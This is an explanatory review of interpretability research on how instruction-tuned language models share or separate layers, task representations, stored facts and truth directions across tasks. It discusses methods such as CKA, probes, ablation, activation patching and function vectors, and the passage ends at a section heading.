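# How knowledge and representations are shared or separated across tasks in instruction-tuned language models

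## What it means for two tasks to share something inside a model

A large language model is a program that computes a probability for every possible next fragment of a text and produces whole answers by repeating that step. An instruction-tuned model has had further training on instructions paired with good responses. It uses the same fixed set of numbers, called weights, to translate, classify, write code and judge statements. Researchers in interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies how models compute their outputs, investigate what those tasks have in common inside the model. If two tasks use the same machinery, a correction made for one should carry over to the other, and a test of one is some evidence about both. Neither inference is safe if each task has its own machinery.

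### From a prompt to an answer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of similar processing steps called layers. The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a model from Meta, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. Each token becomes a vector, which is a list of numbers, and every layer revises that list. The vector at a given layer and token is called an activation. Llama 2 7B, an older and fairly small model, has 32 layers, and each of its activations has 4,096 numbers.

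A layer contains two kinds of small component. Attention heads move information from earlier tokens to later ones, never the other way. MLP neurons (MLP stands for multilayer perceptron) work on one token at a time; they transform what is there and often supply stored facts, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, explain in a long survey of the field. Both kinds add their output to the activation they received. Leaving out a rescaling step, the activation *h* after layer *l* is

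*h*(*l*) = *h*(*l* − 1) + output of the attention heads + output of the MLP neurons.

The last activation is a sum of contributions from every layer below it, so a researcher can remove or replace a single contribution and observe the effect.

In a simplified picture, a language model completes the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of" in three steps. MLP neurons add information about the building at the last token of its name. Attention heads then carry the location to the final token of the prompt. The last step turns the final activation at that token into a score for each entry in the model's vocabulary. "Rome" scores highest, so the model appends it to the text and runs again for the next token.

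Many properties of a text seem to correspond to directions in the space of activations. Like an activation, a direction *w* is a list of 4,096 numbers, and the dot product *h*·*w* gives the position of activation *h* along it. One activation can have positions along many directions at once. A small set of directions defines a subspace.

### What instruction tuning adds

A base model has learned only to predict text, so it may follow a question with more questions. Instruction tuning continues the training on many tasks phrased as instructions. *Layer by Layer* (Zhao, Ziser and Cohen, 2024) used Flan, a well-known recipe that combines more than 60 datasets in twelve clusters, including translation, summarisation and sentiment analysis. Each dataset comes with ten wordings of its instruction. Training draws examples at random from all the datasets, with a cap so that the large ones do not dominate.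 The procedure does not assign tasks to particular parts of the network, so any specialisation arises from the training itself. Developers usually then train the model on human preferences and with reinforcement learning. "Post-training" covers all of these stages, including instruction tuning.

### What two tasks could share

A task, in what follows, is an operation that the prompt calls for, such as translating a word. A question format is only the form in which a prompt asks for one and the same fact. Several different things could be common to two tasks or two formats, and they need not go together:

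- Layers. Part of the stack may treat all inputs in much the same way before the processing of different tasks diverges.
- The representation of the task. Somewhere the activations have to reflect that the prompt wants a translation and not a summary, and the codes for two tasks may overlap.
- Stored facts. That Paris is the capital of France can serve an open question, a multiple-choice question or a statement to verify, in English or in another language. The weights might hold that fact once or several times.
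- The signal for true and false. A direction that separates true from false statements about geography may or may not separate them in logic.
- Behavioural dispositions, such as refusing dangerous requests or agreeing with whatever the user believes.

Two tasks can also appear to share more when one compares large parts of a model than when one compares single neurons. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, looked for circuits, the sets of components that cause a behaviour, in five models of two to four billion weights and on six tasks that included addition, Boolean logic and school science questions. When the components were attention heads and whole blocks of MLP neurons, switching off a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than switching off the circuits of other tasks, though a different method of finding circuits gave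 5.4 points. When the components were single neurons, switching off a task's own circuit harmed performance far more than switching off another task's.

The choice of method matters at least as much. At the coarse grain, the two methods' circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, where 1 means identical, while one of the methods gave circuits for two different tasks an overlap of 0.56. A percentage of shared components therefore means little without the unit and method used to measure it.

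### Four cases

The evidence on each of these candidates falls into four cases.

| Case | What researchers observe | What happens when they intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Common and used | The same components or the same direction turn up in each task | The intervention has the same effect in each task |
| Common but not shown to be used | One classifier can read a property off the activations in every task | Little changes in the model's answers |
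| Shared within families | Similar tasks overlap, dissimilar ones do not | The effect reaches related tasks and stops there |
| Separate | Each task has its own components or direction | Damage to one task leaves the others intact |

"Not shown to be used" is deliberately weak, because an intervention can fail for reasons unrelated to the property. Two tasks can also fall under different cases at once, for example if they use the same layers but separate facts. The cases can coexist even for a single property. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that the same activations contain truth directions of every degree of generality, some valid for all the kinds of truth they tested, some for a few kinds and some for only one. If they are right, "is the truth signal shared?" has no yes-or-no answer, because it depends on which direction is meant and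 which use of it.

### Three kinds of test

The most global test compares whole activations. The usual measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA). One runs a set of inputs through a model, builds a table of how alike each pair of activations is, builds the same table for another model or layer, and checks how well the two agree. With *K* and *L* for the centred tables,

CKA = Tr(*KL*) / √(Tr(*KK*) · Tr(*LL*)),

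where Tr(*KL*) amounts to multiplying the tables entry by entry and adding up. The result is 1 when the tables match up to a change of scale and near 0 when they have nothing in common. Zhao and colleagues used it to compare a model trained on all the Flan tasks with more than 60 specialists, each trained on one. High similarity to a specialist at some layer suggests that the general model arranges that task's inputs as the specialist does. CKA cannot identify the property behind the resemblance, though, or establish that later layers make any use of it. Two sets of activations may match because the inputs differ in length or topic in ways that both register.

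A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, trained to read one property from a model's activations. A linear probe computes *h*·*w* + *b*, where *h* is the activation vector and the direction *w* and offset *b* are learned from labelled examples. To test for sharing, researchers train the probe on task A and score it on task B. The usual score is the AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. A score of 0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect, and anything below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank negative examples above positive ones. A sensible control is to train the same kind of probe on random labels. If it does nearly as well, the original probe is fitting noise.

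When a probe transfers between two tasks, the property it detects is readable in the same way in both. This shows only that the information is available. The model may not use it, because an activation can carry information left over from earlier processing that no later component reads. *What do your logits know?* (2026) treats this gap between availability and causal use as well established. Low probe scores are harder to interpret than high ones. Belinkov (2021) noted in *Probing Classifiers* that researchers often took a low score to mean that the property was absent, and Barez and colleagues now list that conclusion among the inappropriate uses of probing.

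To find out what a model uses, one has to interfere with it. Ablation switches a component off by setting its output to zero or to its average. The same can be done to a direction, by subtracting from each activation its component along *w*:

*h*′ = *h* − (*h*·*w* / ‖*w*‖²) *w*.

Researchers can test whether a model needs a component by removing it and checking whether the model's answers get worse. To test whether two tasks share components, they can remove what task A relies on and then measure performance on task B. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026) formalizes this test for stored facts. Removing the components behind "France, capital, Paris" for open questions must spoil that answer but leave intact the same fact in other formats and other facts in open questions. These tests need a control because removing any part of a network reduces its capacity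 somewhat. Li and Subramani compared each circuit against a random set with the same number and mix of components.

Activation patching replaces one of a model's activations with another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe the steps in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Researchers run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its activations. They then run it on "The Colosseum is in", overwrite one activation with its saved counterpart, and check whether the answer moves from Rome towards Paris. They repeat this for the other activations. Because the prompts differ only in the landmark, a shift in the answer points to components that deal with the landmark. Ablation, which deletes an activation, is less precise because it also disturbs whatever else the component contributes, including the information that the text is in English.

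Interventions give the strongest evidence of the three, but a null result is only weak evidence that a component doesn't matter. Suppose either of two attention heads can produce the answer on its own. Removing one changes nothing, even though both matter. Copying either one from an intact run into a corrupted run restores the answer. Real models do contain such backups. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which other components compensated for about 70 per cent of the effect lost after an ablation. They add that a patching result holds only for the kind of prompts used to obtain it.

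### Two mistaken inferences

A probe trained on one task can fail on another even when the two tasks share a direction. Many directions may work on the first task, and the probe finds only one of them. If a property specific to task A separates A's examples more sharply than the general property does, training will favour the specific one, and the probe will fail on task B. Ying and colleagues found this with probes for truth, where a probe trained on all kinds of statement together worked in cases where probes trained on a single kind had failed.

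An attention head that is active in two tasks may do a different job in each. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) estimates that about 90 per cent of the heads in GPT-2 small do at least two different things. One head copies digits and also helps to predict the encoded strings at the end of web addresses. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) points out that ablating such a head shows that it matters, but not which function it served.

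*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) found that two tasks shared some attention heads that helped with both and others that helped with only one. It studied GPT-2 Medium, a small base model. In one task the model had to work out which of two people receives a gift, and in the other it had to give the colour of one of three objects. Of the 32 most important heads, 25 were the same in both tasks. Some of these copied a word from the prompt into the answer in both. Another group, which suppresses the giver's name in the gift task, was also active in the colour task, but there it suppressed all the colours and slightly hindered the right answer. When the researchers adjusted four heads so that the colour task ran more like the gift task, accuracy rose from 49.6 to 93.7 per cent, so the model could use the same components for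 both tasks but had been using them well for only one. GPT-2 is old and had no instruction tuning, so the percentages may not carry over to current models, but the need to check what a head does in each task surely does.

### An invented example

In this invented example, a probe trained on task A scores an AUROC of 0.95 on A and 0.55 on task B. A probe trained on both tasks scores 0.94 on each. When researchers remove the first probe's direction from the model, the model's accuracy drops on A but does not change on B.

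By itself, the 0.55 score on B fits the separate case, but it rules out only that A's probe found a direction that works equally well for B. Testing for sharing within families takes at least a third task. If A's probe scored 0.93 on a task C that resembles A, that would be evidence of such sharing.

The 0.94 makes a common direction possible, so it supports the case of common but not shown to be used, though less firmly than it seems to. Suppose the label shifts activations along direction *a* in task A and along an unrelated direction *b* in task B. A joint probe can learn *a* + *b*. On A's examples, *a* separates the labels and *b* adds a little noise, and on B's the reverse holds. The probe therefore does almost as well on each task as a probe trained on that task alone, even though the tasks share no direction. Ying and colleagues consider an explanation of this kind for their general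 truth direction, which was easy to read but did not help when they used it to steer the model.

The removal supports the view that the two tasks use separate directions, because the model relies on that direction in A but can do B without it. B may still have a backup that takes over when the direction is removed. It is also not yet known whether both tasks use some other direction, because nobody has intervened on the joint one.

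Removing the joint direction could give a misleading result. If that direction is only *a* + *b*, removing it weakens both *a* and *b*, and both tasks may suffer even if they share no mechanism. It is better to remove *a* and *b* first and then train a new joint probe on what remains. If the new probe still scores well on both tasks, and also on a third task it was not trained on, there is a common direction to test. If removing that direction harms all three tasks more than removing a random direction does, that would be evidence that the direction is common to the tasks and that the model uses it.

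## Which layers tasks have in common

Zhao and colleagues mapped the layers of one small model and found that the lower layers do work that all tasks need, while processing differs by task higher up. Later work on other models supports parts of this map but also finds structure shared across tasks in the upper layers.

### A map of Llama 2

Zhao and colleagues compared a general model with single-task specialists, all tuned from the base version of Llama 2 7B. They trained the general model on eleven of the twelve Flan clusters and held the twelfth, a miscellany that includes maths questions and grammar judgements, out of its training as a test. All the tuning used LoRA, an efficient method that freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them.

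For each dataset, the researchers ran the same instructions through the generalist and the matching specialist. At every layer they kept the activation at the last token. With *n* instructions this gives two tables, *Y* and *Z*, each with *n* rows and 4,096 columns. After centring, the tables of likeness in the CKA formula are

*K* = *YY*ᵀ and *L* = *ZZ*ᵀ.

Each entry of *K* is the dot product of two instructions' activations in the generalist, and *L* holds the same products for the specialist. CKA is the cosine of the angle between *K* and *L* when each is written as a single list of numbers. Rotating the axes of activation space changes neither *K* nor *L*, so CKA depends on how the inputs lie relative to one another and not on what each direction encodes.

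Comparing the specialists with the base model instead of the generalist gives a baseline. The base model resembled the specialists closely in the early layers and less and less further up, but how far the similarity fell depended on the task. In the upper layers it stayed high for answering questions from memory, commonsense reasoning, paraphrase detection and sentiment analysis, and was low for translation, summarisation, reading comprehension, turning structured data into text, and working out what a pronoun refers to. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the base model already encodes the first group of tasks, though the comparison shows only that specialising in them rearranges the activations little.

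The generalist behaved differently, and its pattern is the basis for the three groups of layers.

| Layers | Name | The generalist compared with the specialists |
|---|---|---|
| 1–9 | Shared | For many tasks, less similar to them than the base model is |
| 10–15 | Transition | Very similar to all of them |
| 16–32 | Refinement | Still similar, though somewhat less |

Two further measurements point to a change around layer 10. Up to that layer, the base model and the generalist need about the same number of dimensions to account for 99 per cent of the variation in their activations. From the transition layers on, the generalist needs more. Its activations also separate more clearly by type of task than the base model's in two-dimensional plots.

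### Does low similarity mean sharing?

The evidence that layers 1 to 9 are shared across tasks is indirect. The generalist's representations in these layers have low similarity to the specialists', and Zhao and colleagues infer that the generalist has learned representations general enough for every task. They did not compare the tasks with each other in those layers. The low similarity could also come from longer training, since the generalist trained for up to 100,000 steps and the specialists for up to 10,000, giving it more opportunity to drift from their common starting point. A better test would be to train two generalists on separate halves of the tasks. If their early layers came to resemble each other more than either resembled the base model, that would be evidence that training on many tasks produces a general representation.

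The high similarity between the base model and the specialists is better evidence that tasks share early layers. Each specialist's early activations hardly changed from the base model's, whichever dataset it was trained on. The early processing that Llama 2 had learned from predicting text was evidently adequate for all of the datasets.

CKA values also need a baseline. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an average CKA of 0.864 for pairs of untrained models with random weights, against 0.612 for pairs of trained models. For four base models, CKA was also higher on problems that none of them solved (0.962) than on problems that all of them solved (0.827). High CKA can therefore come from the architecture or the inputs, and does not show that two models compute the same answer. Zhao and colleagues compare the generalist's CKA with the base model's on the same inputs, which is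 stronger evidence than either value alone.

The held-out tasks only partly fit the three-part map. For several tasks, the base model was slightly closer to the specialists than the generalist was up to about layer 12. In higher layers the generalist became equally close, then closer. But similarity varied so much between tasks that the researchers could not identify any transition layers, and they state that the map does not generalise to unseen tasks. They suggest that the more general early layers help the model with new instructions, but their scores do not show whether this is so. The generalist scored lower than the specialist on every held-out dataset, with 34.9 against 70.9 per cent on grammatical judgements and 4.4 against 35.5 per cent on maths questions, and the paper gives no base-model scores for these datasets. Tuning did raise accuracy on MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions,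 from 41.3 to 47.8 per cent, but there is no evidence linking the gain to layers 1 to 9.

The closest thing to a replication is *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (Liu, Hsiung and colleagues, 2025). It measures how similar each layer's activations are to those of neighbouring layers, where low similarity means the representation is changing quickly. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, which Meta tuned itself, the representation changed quickly between layers 8 and 14 on every dataset tested, and changed little after layer 15. That agrees well with a transition at layers 10 to 15. However, because the change happens on every dataset, it looks like a stage that all inputs go through and need not be where tasks diverge. The similarity curves for other models have different shapes, so these layer numbers are specific to Llama 2.

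Liu and colleagues also tuned each of five chat and instruction models on five datasets. They then restored groups of layers to their earlier state and measured how much the model's errors increased. The ranking of layers by importance was similar across datasets, with average rank correlations between 0.61 and 0.87. Different tasks therefore tend to alter the same layers, though perhaps in different ways.

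The layers that change most during fine-tuning are also not necessarily the ones a task depends on. Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, trained four models of up to seven billion weights on sentiment classification, question answering and translation, updating all the weights. They estimated which components each task depended on and checked the estimates with activation patching. The layers that held most of the important components were largely unrelated to the layers whose activations and attention had changed most. Overlap in components also did not lead to transfer between dissimilar tasks, and training on one task could even harm another that shared many of its components.

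### Comparing the tasks directly

Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DecodeShare*, made the comparison that the Llama 2 map lacks. They ran three instruction-tuned models of about seven billion weights, including Llama-2-7B-Chat, on arithmetic, commonsense questions, fact verification and other tasks, and recorded activations while the models were writing their answers. They subtracted each task's average activation, pooled the results, and computed the main directions along which they varied. They counted a direction as shared only if it accounted for at least 0.1% of the variation in every task. The shared directions made up at most a few per cent of the available dimensions. At layer 10 of Llama-2-7B-Chat, one version of the shared set had 32 dimensions out of 4,096.

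The researchers then removed the shared subspace while the model was answering, by subtracting each activation's component along every shared direction. The table shows the percentage accuracy when they removed 48 dimensions at layer 10. The values in the guessing column are calculated from the number of options per question.

| Benchmark | Guessing | Intact | Shared directions removed | Random directions removed |
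|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 20 | 53.3 | 23.1 | 53.5 |
| StrategyQA | 50 | 49.6 | 52.8 | 49.6 |
| PIQA | 50 | 69.1 | 52.7 | 69.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | 25 | 51.5 | 26.5 | 51.9 |
| OpenBookQA | 25 | 51.2 | 27.2 | 51.8 |
| QASC | 12.5 | 48.9 | 13.7 | 49.5 |
| LogiQA | 25 | 32.1 | 23.2 | 32.1 |

Removing this subspace lowered every score to about the level of guessing, except on one benchmark where the score was already that low. In terms of the four cases, the subspace is common and used. Controls that removed a matched amount of activation did little harm, and the damage remained when the researchers tested a task they had left out of the search for shared directions.

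The subspace's contribution is less clear. In one experiment, Shao and colleagues repaired a damaged run by inserting the shared component from a different question that the model had answered correctly. This worked about as often as inserting the component from the same question, so the shared component cannot be carrying the particular answer. It seems to hold something the model needs to settle on any answer, which fits the finding that its directions line up with words and symbols that frame an answer, such as line breaks and digits. Its role goes beyond the last step of choosing an output token. Removing the three dimensions most closely tied to that step did no harm, but removing the other 29 cut accuracy from 44.1 to 27.3 per cent.

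Shao and colleagues found shared directions at each of the depths they examined in detail, layers 4, 10 and 24. Layer 24 of Llama 2 is well inside the refinement group, so common processing does not stop at layer 9. The two studies used activations from different moments, which may explain some of the discrepancy. Zhao and colleagues took activations at the end of the instruction, before the model had written anything. When Shao and colleagues derived a subspace from activations at that moment and removed it while the model was answering, accuracy did not fall.

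### Separate subspaces for right answers

*Same Benchmark, Same Subspace* (Kim and Lee, 2026), a study of far more models, appears to favour separation. It covers 50 models from six architecture families and three benchmarks: MMLU, the medical exam questions of MedQA, and AGIEval, which draws on admission and qualification exams. For each model and benchmark, Kim and Lee looked for the readout subspace, the few dimensions of the model's activations that a linear classifier needs to identify correct answers. Separately trained models have no common axes, so one cannot compare their subspaces directly. Kim and Lee therefore used the Gram cosine, a measure that does not depend on the axes. A Gram matrix is a table of dot products between examples, like *K* and *L* above.

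Within one benchmark, the readout subspaces of unrelated models had a Gram cosine of up to 0.87, compared with about 0.001 for random subspaces. Subspaces from different benchmarks were nearly orthogonal, except that those from benchmarks with similar demands partly overlapped, which fits the pattern of sharing within families of similar tasks.

Tasks can have layers in common and still have nearly orthogonal readout subspaces, because the methods measure different parts of the activation. CKA compares the whole arrangement of the inputs, and the properties that vary most dominate the result. A readout subspace contains only the few dimensions that help with one distinction. A model could represent two tasks in almost the same way and still encode their correct answers along different directions. Near-orthogonality is also expected in a large space, since two random directions in 4,096 dimensions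 typically have a cosine of about 1/√4096, or 0.016. The agreement between unrelated models therefore needs more explanation than the disagreement between benchmarks, and it probably comes partly from giving every model the same questions.

A probe can also read information from a subspace that the model does not use. *When and How Long?* (Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss, 2026) gives a clear example from reasoning about calendar dates. A probe could read the day of the year from the activations, but removing its direction had no effect on the model's answers. Removing a different, four-dimensional subspace at the same layer destroyed performance. The angle between the probe's direction and this subspace was no smaller than expected by chance. Kim and Lee's classifiers may likewise have found features that reveal the right answer on one benchmark but that the model ignores. The same doubt applies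 to *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025), whose title states a similar result for the directions that separate correct from mistaken answers.

A benchmark also combines a subject with an answer format. *Logical subspace in LLMs* (2026) reports a subspace in a late layer of Qwen3-8B that controls the output when the model has to answer a logic problem with 1 or 2. Interfering with this subspace reduced MMLU accuracy to zero when the options were numbered 1 and 2, but did not have this effect when they were labeled A and B. So the same questions can depend on different late-layer subspaces when the answer symbols change. This cannot explain all of Kim and Lee's result, because their benchmarks are mostly multiple-choice and should share answer symbols. But "orthogonal across benchmarks" should not be read as "orthogonal across kinds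 of reasoning" until someone has varied subject and answer format separately.

Given this evidence and the experiments of Shao and colleagues, tasks most likely share what a model needs to produce an answer, while the features that mark a particular answer as correct differ between benchmarks. Nobody has yet looked for both in the same model on the same questions.

### A common space in Claude

Shared content does appear in larger and newer models. Anthropic studied mainly its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, with checks on the smaller Haiku 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5. Its paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, is named after a neuroscience theory in which a small part of the brain's activity is available to many processes at once. Anthropic also published a post for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (July 2026). Only the functional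 claim is relevant here, which is that Claude has a limited set of internal representations that many different operations can read.

To find them, the researchers asked how a small push to an activation changes what the model will say. For layer *l* they computed the average

*J*(*l*) = average of ∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(*l*, *t*), for all tokens *t*′ from *t* onwards,

over a thousand prompts. Each derivative describes how the last layer's activation, at the same token or a later one, responds to a change at layer *l*. Combining the average with the model's final scoring step yields one direction for each entry in the vocabulary. A push along the "France" direction makes the model more disposed to say "France" at some point, whether or not it is about to do so. Typically about 25 such directions are active at once, and they never account for more than a tenth of the variation in the activations.

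The most relevant experiment tested whether different operations read the same direction. The researchers took prompts that ask for the capital of France, its language and its continent, and replaced the "France" direction with the "China" direction. Sonnet 4.5 then gave China's capital, language and continent, which a single exchange could not have achieved if each operation had its own code for the country. Across sixteen operations on countries, months, animals and number words, the exchange put the predicted answer first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and worst for number words. Even at double strength, it failed in nearly half the trials, and small numbers may have a separate code that the method misses.

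Other experiments suggest that sharing has limits, because two tasks that need the same information can get it in different ways. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its activations. When asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, the model now named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to, and it still detected a French sentence inserted into the text.

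The division held across a wider set of fourteen tasks. Removing the ten most active directions at each token, over a range of layers, barely affected MMLU, sentiment classification, grammar judgements or extracting an answer from a given text. It severely damaged translation, summarisation, analogies and questions that take two steps of inference. Answer length may explain part of the difference, because the first set of tasks needs short answers and most of the second needs longer ones, in which small errors can accumulate. It can't explain all of it, because analogies and two-step questions also have short answers. MMLU survived here, but performance on multiple-choice questions in particular collapsed when Shao and colleagues removed their subspace, so the two groups have probably found different things that tasks share.

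In Claude, the common space occupies the layers from about 38 to 92 per cent of the way up. That would be roughly layers 12 to 29 in a 32-layer model. Zhao and colleagues assign most of those layers to refinement towards specific tasks. Both descriptions can be right if tasks use a common code to hold different content. A translation prompt and a geography question would then form separate clusters in a plot, but later components would process the concepts in both the same way. The lower boundary is uncertain because the researchers who studied Claude acknowledge that their method may fail to detect shared content in the first third of the layers.

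Independent evidence from open models is consistent with this. *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a concept subspace that stays similar across contexts and appears in the middle to late layers of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. The subspace appears relatively later in Qwen2.5, which is another reason not to apply one model's layer numbers to another.

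### What tuning alters

Most of this common structure seems to come from the base model. Li and colleagues translated the activation at each layer directly into a prediction, both before and after tuning. The early layers predicted poorly both times, and tuning mostly improved the later layers. Tuning also changed attention patterns much less in the larger of two Llama models than in the smaller one.

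*PRISM* (2026) examined two later stages of training separately in three newer models, Granite-3.3, Llama-3.1 and Nemotron-H. Mid-training, a further round of training on selected data, changed activations differently across models. In Granite the largest change was at the output layer on maths problems, and in Llama it was on ordinary web text. CKA between activations before and after reinforcement learning was above 0.998 at every layer for encyclopaedia articles, web pages and maths problems.

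CKA can miss important changes even when its value is that high. Suppose two models agree perfectly on one property with variance 1, and each also has a second property with variance 0.04, but these second properties sort the inputs in completely unrelated ways. The variances enter the formula squared, so CKA = 1 / (1 + 0.04²) = 0.9984, even though the second property is entirely different in the two models. The experiments on Claude show that directions with little variance can be important to behaviour. A CKA close to 1 therefore shows that the broad arrangement of the inputs has survived, but not whether the model uses it as before.

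The Anthropic researchers instead used the vocabulary directions to compare a base model with its post-trained version, and they did find a difference. After post-training, the assistant's reactions, such as empathy or concern about safety, appeared in the common space while the model was still reading the user's message.

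## How a model represents which task it has been given

Tasks can use the same layers only if the activations reflect which task the model is doing. The prompts "Japan: Tokyo; Chile: Santiago; Egypt:" and "Map a country to its capital city. Egypt:" have the same answer, "Cairo", but the only word they share is "Egypt". Perhaps both prompts put the model into the same internal state, which later layers then use to produce the answer. Or the model may work out the task in one way from examples and in another way from instructions.

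Two studies that included some of the same models measured how far instructions and examples rely on the same attention heads. One found that they have only 4 of their 20 most important heads in common, and the other that they share 73 per cent of heads. Both results are probably right, because the studies selected the heads by different criteria.

### Function vectors

The lower figure comes from a method that Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, developed for base models and for prompts made only of examples. They wanted to know whether a model that has just read several pairs of opposites has a code for "antonym" in its activations, and whether that code would work elsewhere. The procedure has six steps:

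1. Collect prompts that contain examples of one task and a new query, and keep those the model answers correctly. Record what each attention head outputs at the last token, and average each head's output over the prompts. Averaging removes most of what is specific to one query and keeps what the prompts have in common.
2. Shuffle the answers among the examples, so that no rule connects the pairs any longer.
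3. Run the model on a shuffled prompt, but set the output of one head to its average from step 1. The head's score is the resulting rise in the probability of the correct answer:

   score = *P*(correct | shuffled prompt, head set to its average) − *P*(correct | shuffled prompt).

4. Do this for every head, average the scores over prompts and tasks, and keep the highest-scoring heads. Todd and colleagues kept 20 of the 1,024 heads in Llama 2 7B.
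5. For a given task *t*, add up the average outputs of those heads. The sum is the function vector *v*(*t*).
6. Add *v*(*t*) to the activation at the last token of a new prompt, about a third of the way up the layers.

The vector can make a model perform a task that the prompt doesn't mention. Averaged over six tasks, Llama 2 70B gave the intended answer to a bare query such as "Egypt:" in 8.2 per cent of cases without the vector and 83.8 per cent with it. With shuffled examples, the vector raised accuracy from 52.3 to 96.5 per cent. The accuracy without the vector was higher here because a model can guess some tasks even from wrong pairs. These percentages cover only queries that the model answers correctly when given ten proper examples, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector can trigger.

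A task's vector also works outside lists of examples. When Todd and colleagues added the antonym vector to a sentence beginning 'The word "x" means', the small model GPT-J completed it with an antonym 55.2 per cent of the time, compared with 1.5 per cent without the vector. Adding the vector in late layers has little effect, so it probably starts a computation that later layers carry out rather than containing the answer itself.

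All the tasks use the same set of heads, and only the content of the heads' output differs. Step 4 partly guarantees this, because averaging over tasks favours heads that matter in many of them. It did not guarantee that vectors from these heads would work so widely, but on 34 further tasks they brought Llama 2 70B to 74.2 per cent on bare queries. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) used the same scoring on 37 tasks. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) summarises that paper's result as showing that these heads are the main reason models can learn a task from a few examples.

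### Vectors from instructions

Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) extended the procedure to instructions in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* They had the large model Llama-3.1-405B write short and long instructions for each task from examples. For each model and task, they used the five instructions that worked best.

Because an instruction has no answers to shuffle, the researchers made uninformative prompts by replacing each instruction with a text of about the same length and probability: a string of tokens sampled from the model, a snippet of Wikipedia, or an instruction for a different task. For example, they replaced "Create an opposing term" with "In normal gas exchange" or "Change to past state". They then scored the heads as before and averaged the scores over all three kinds of replacement.

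The study covered 50 datasets and twelve models of one to eight billion parameters, with most of the analysis on Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. Instruction vectors raised accuracy on bare queries, in the best models from below 20 to above 50 per cent. They were much less effective on prompts with shuffled examples, where vectors from examples remained clearly better.

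If instructions and examples produced the same code, the top heads should be the same. In the 3B models 7 of 20 were, and in the 8B models only 4, both before and after post-training. To judge those numbers one needs to know how many matches chance would give. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers of 32 heads, or 1,024 in all, so two random sets of 20 would have

20 × 20 / 1,024 ≈ 0.4

heads in common. Four is ten times that, and random choice would produce four or more matches less than once in a thousand attempts. The 3B models have 672 heads, so chance would give about 0.6 against the observed 7. Random choice from the whole model is a lenient comparison, though, because both kinds of vector come mainly from the middle of the stack. If all the top heads lay in the same eight layers, chance alone would give 1.6 matches. Four would still be more than that, but less impressively so.

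The overlap is real, but 16 of the 20 heads differ. The cut-off at 20 somewhat exaggerates the difference, since a head that ranks 19th for examples and 21st for instructions counts as unshared. The cut-off also suits instructions less well, because their effect is spread more thinly across heads. Among the top 20 heads, the average score for examples was two to five times the average for instructions, depending on the model.

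Davidson and colleagues also added both vectors at once, which nearly always gave higher accuracy than adding either alone. Each vector may contain information that the other lacks, but adding two vectors also changes the activation more. As a control, the researchers added the same vector twice, and some models improved about as much. The control did less well when they chose the best layer for each model, and when they tested a vector on the kind of prompt it did not come from. Some of the gain therefore seems to come from complementary information, but how much is unclear.

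In another experiment, Davidson and colleagues selected heads with one kind of prompt, either instructions or examples, and summed those heads' average outputs on the other kind. Both combinations did worse than ordinary vectors, but selecting heads with instructions and recording their outputs on examples mostly did better than the reverse. They infer that working out a task from examples is the more basic ability, and that following instructions relies on heads that play a minor role in working from examples.

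That is plausible, but the asymmetry is weak evidence for it, because the better mixture also uses recordings from examples, where the signal is stronger anyway. The heads' relative scores even point slightly the other way. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the instruction heads' average score on example prompts was 25 per cent of the example heads' score, while the example heads' average score on instruction prompts was 28 per cent of the instruction heads' score. The two sets share 4 of 20 heads, which alone could account for most of both figures.

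### What post-training adds

Instruction vectors work considerably better in post-trained models than in base models. To find out which training stage is responsible, Davidson and colleagues tested OLMo-2 7B, whose developers published a version after each stage. Vectors from examples worked in all four versions. Instruction vectors improved after instruction tuning and again after training on human preferences, but hardly changed after the final round of reinforcement learning.

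The base version of OLMo-2 could already follow instructions. With the five best instructions per task, it answered 82 per cent of queries correctly, against 84 per cent for the final version. Post-training thus changed how well 20 heads capture the task much more than it changed accuracy on these simple tasks. The base model must have represented the instructed task in some form that the method detects poorly, perhaps spread over more heads.

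Adding instruction vectors from post-trained models to the corresponding base models raised accuracy substantially in three base models, bringing it close to what the same vectors achieved in the post-trained versions. The Llama 3.2 base models gained little or nothing. At least in the first three, the later layers could already use the vectors before post-training. Post-training seems to have made these models better at producing the vectors from an instruction.

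### Heads whose output names the task

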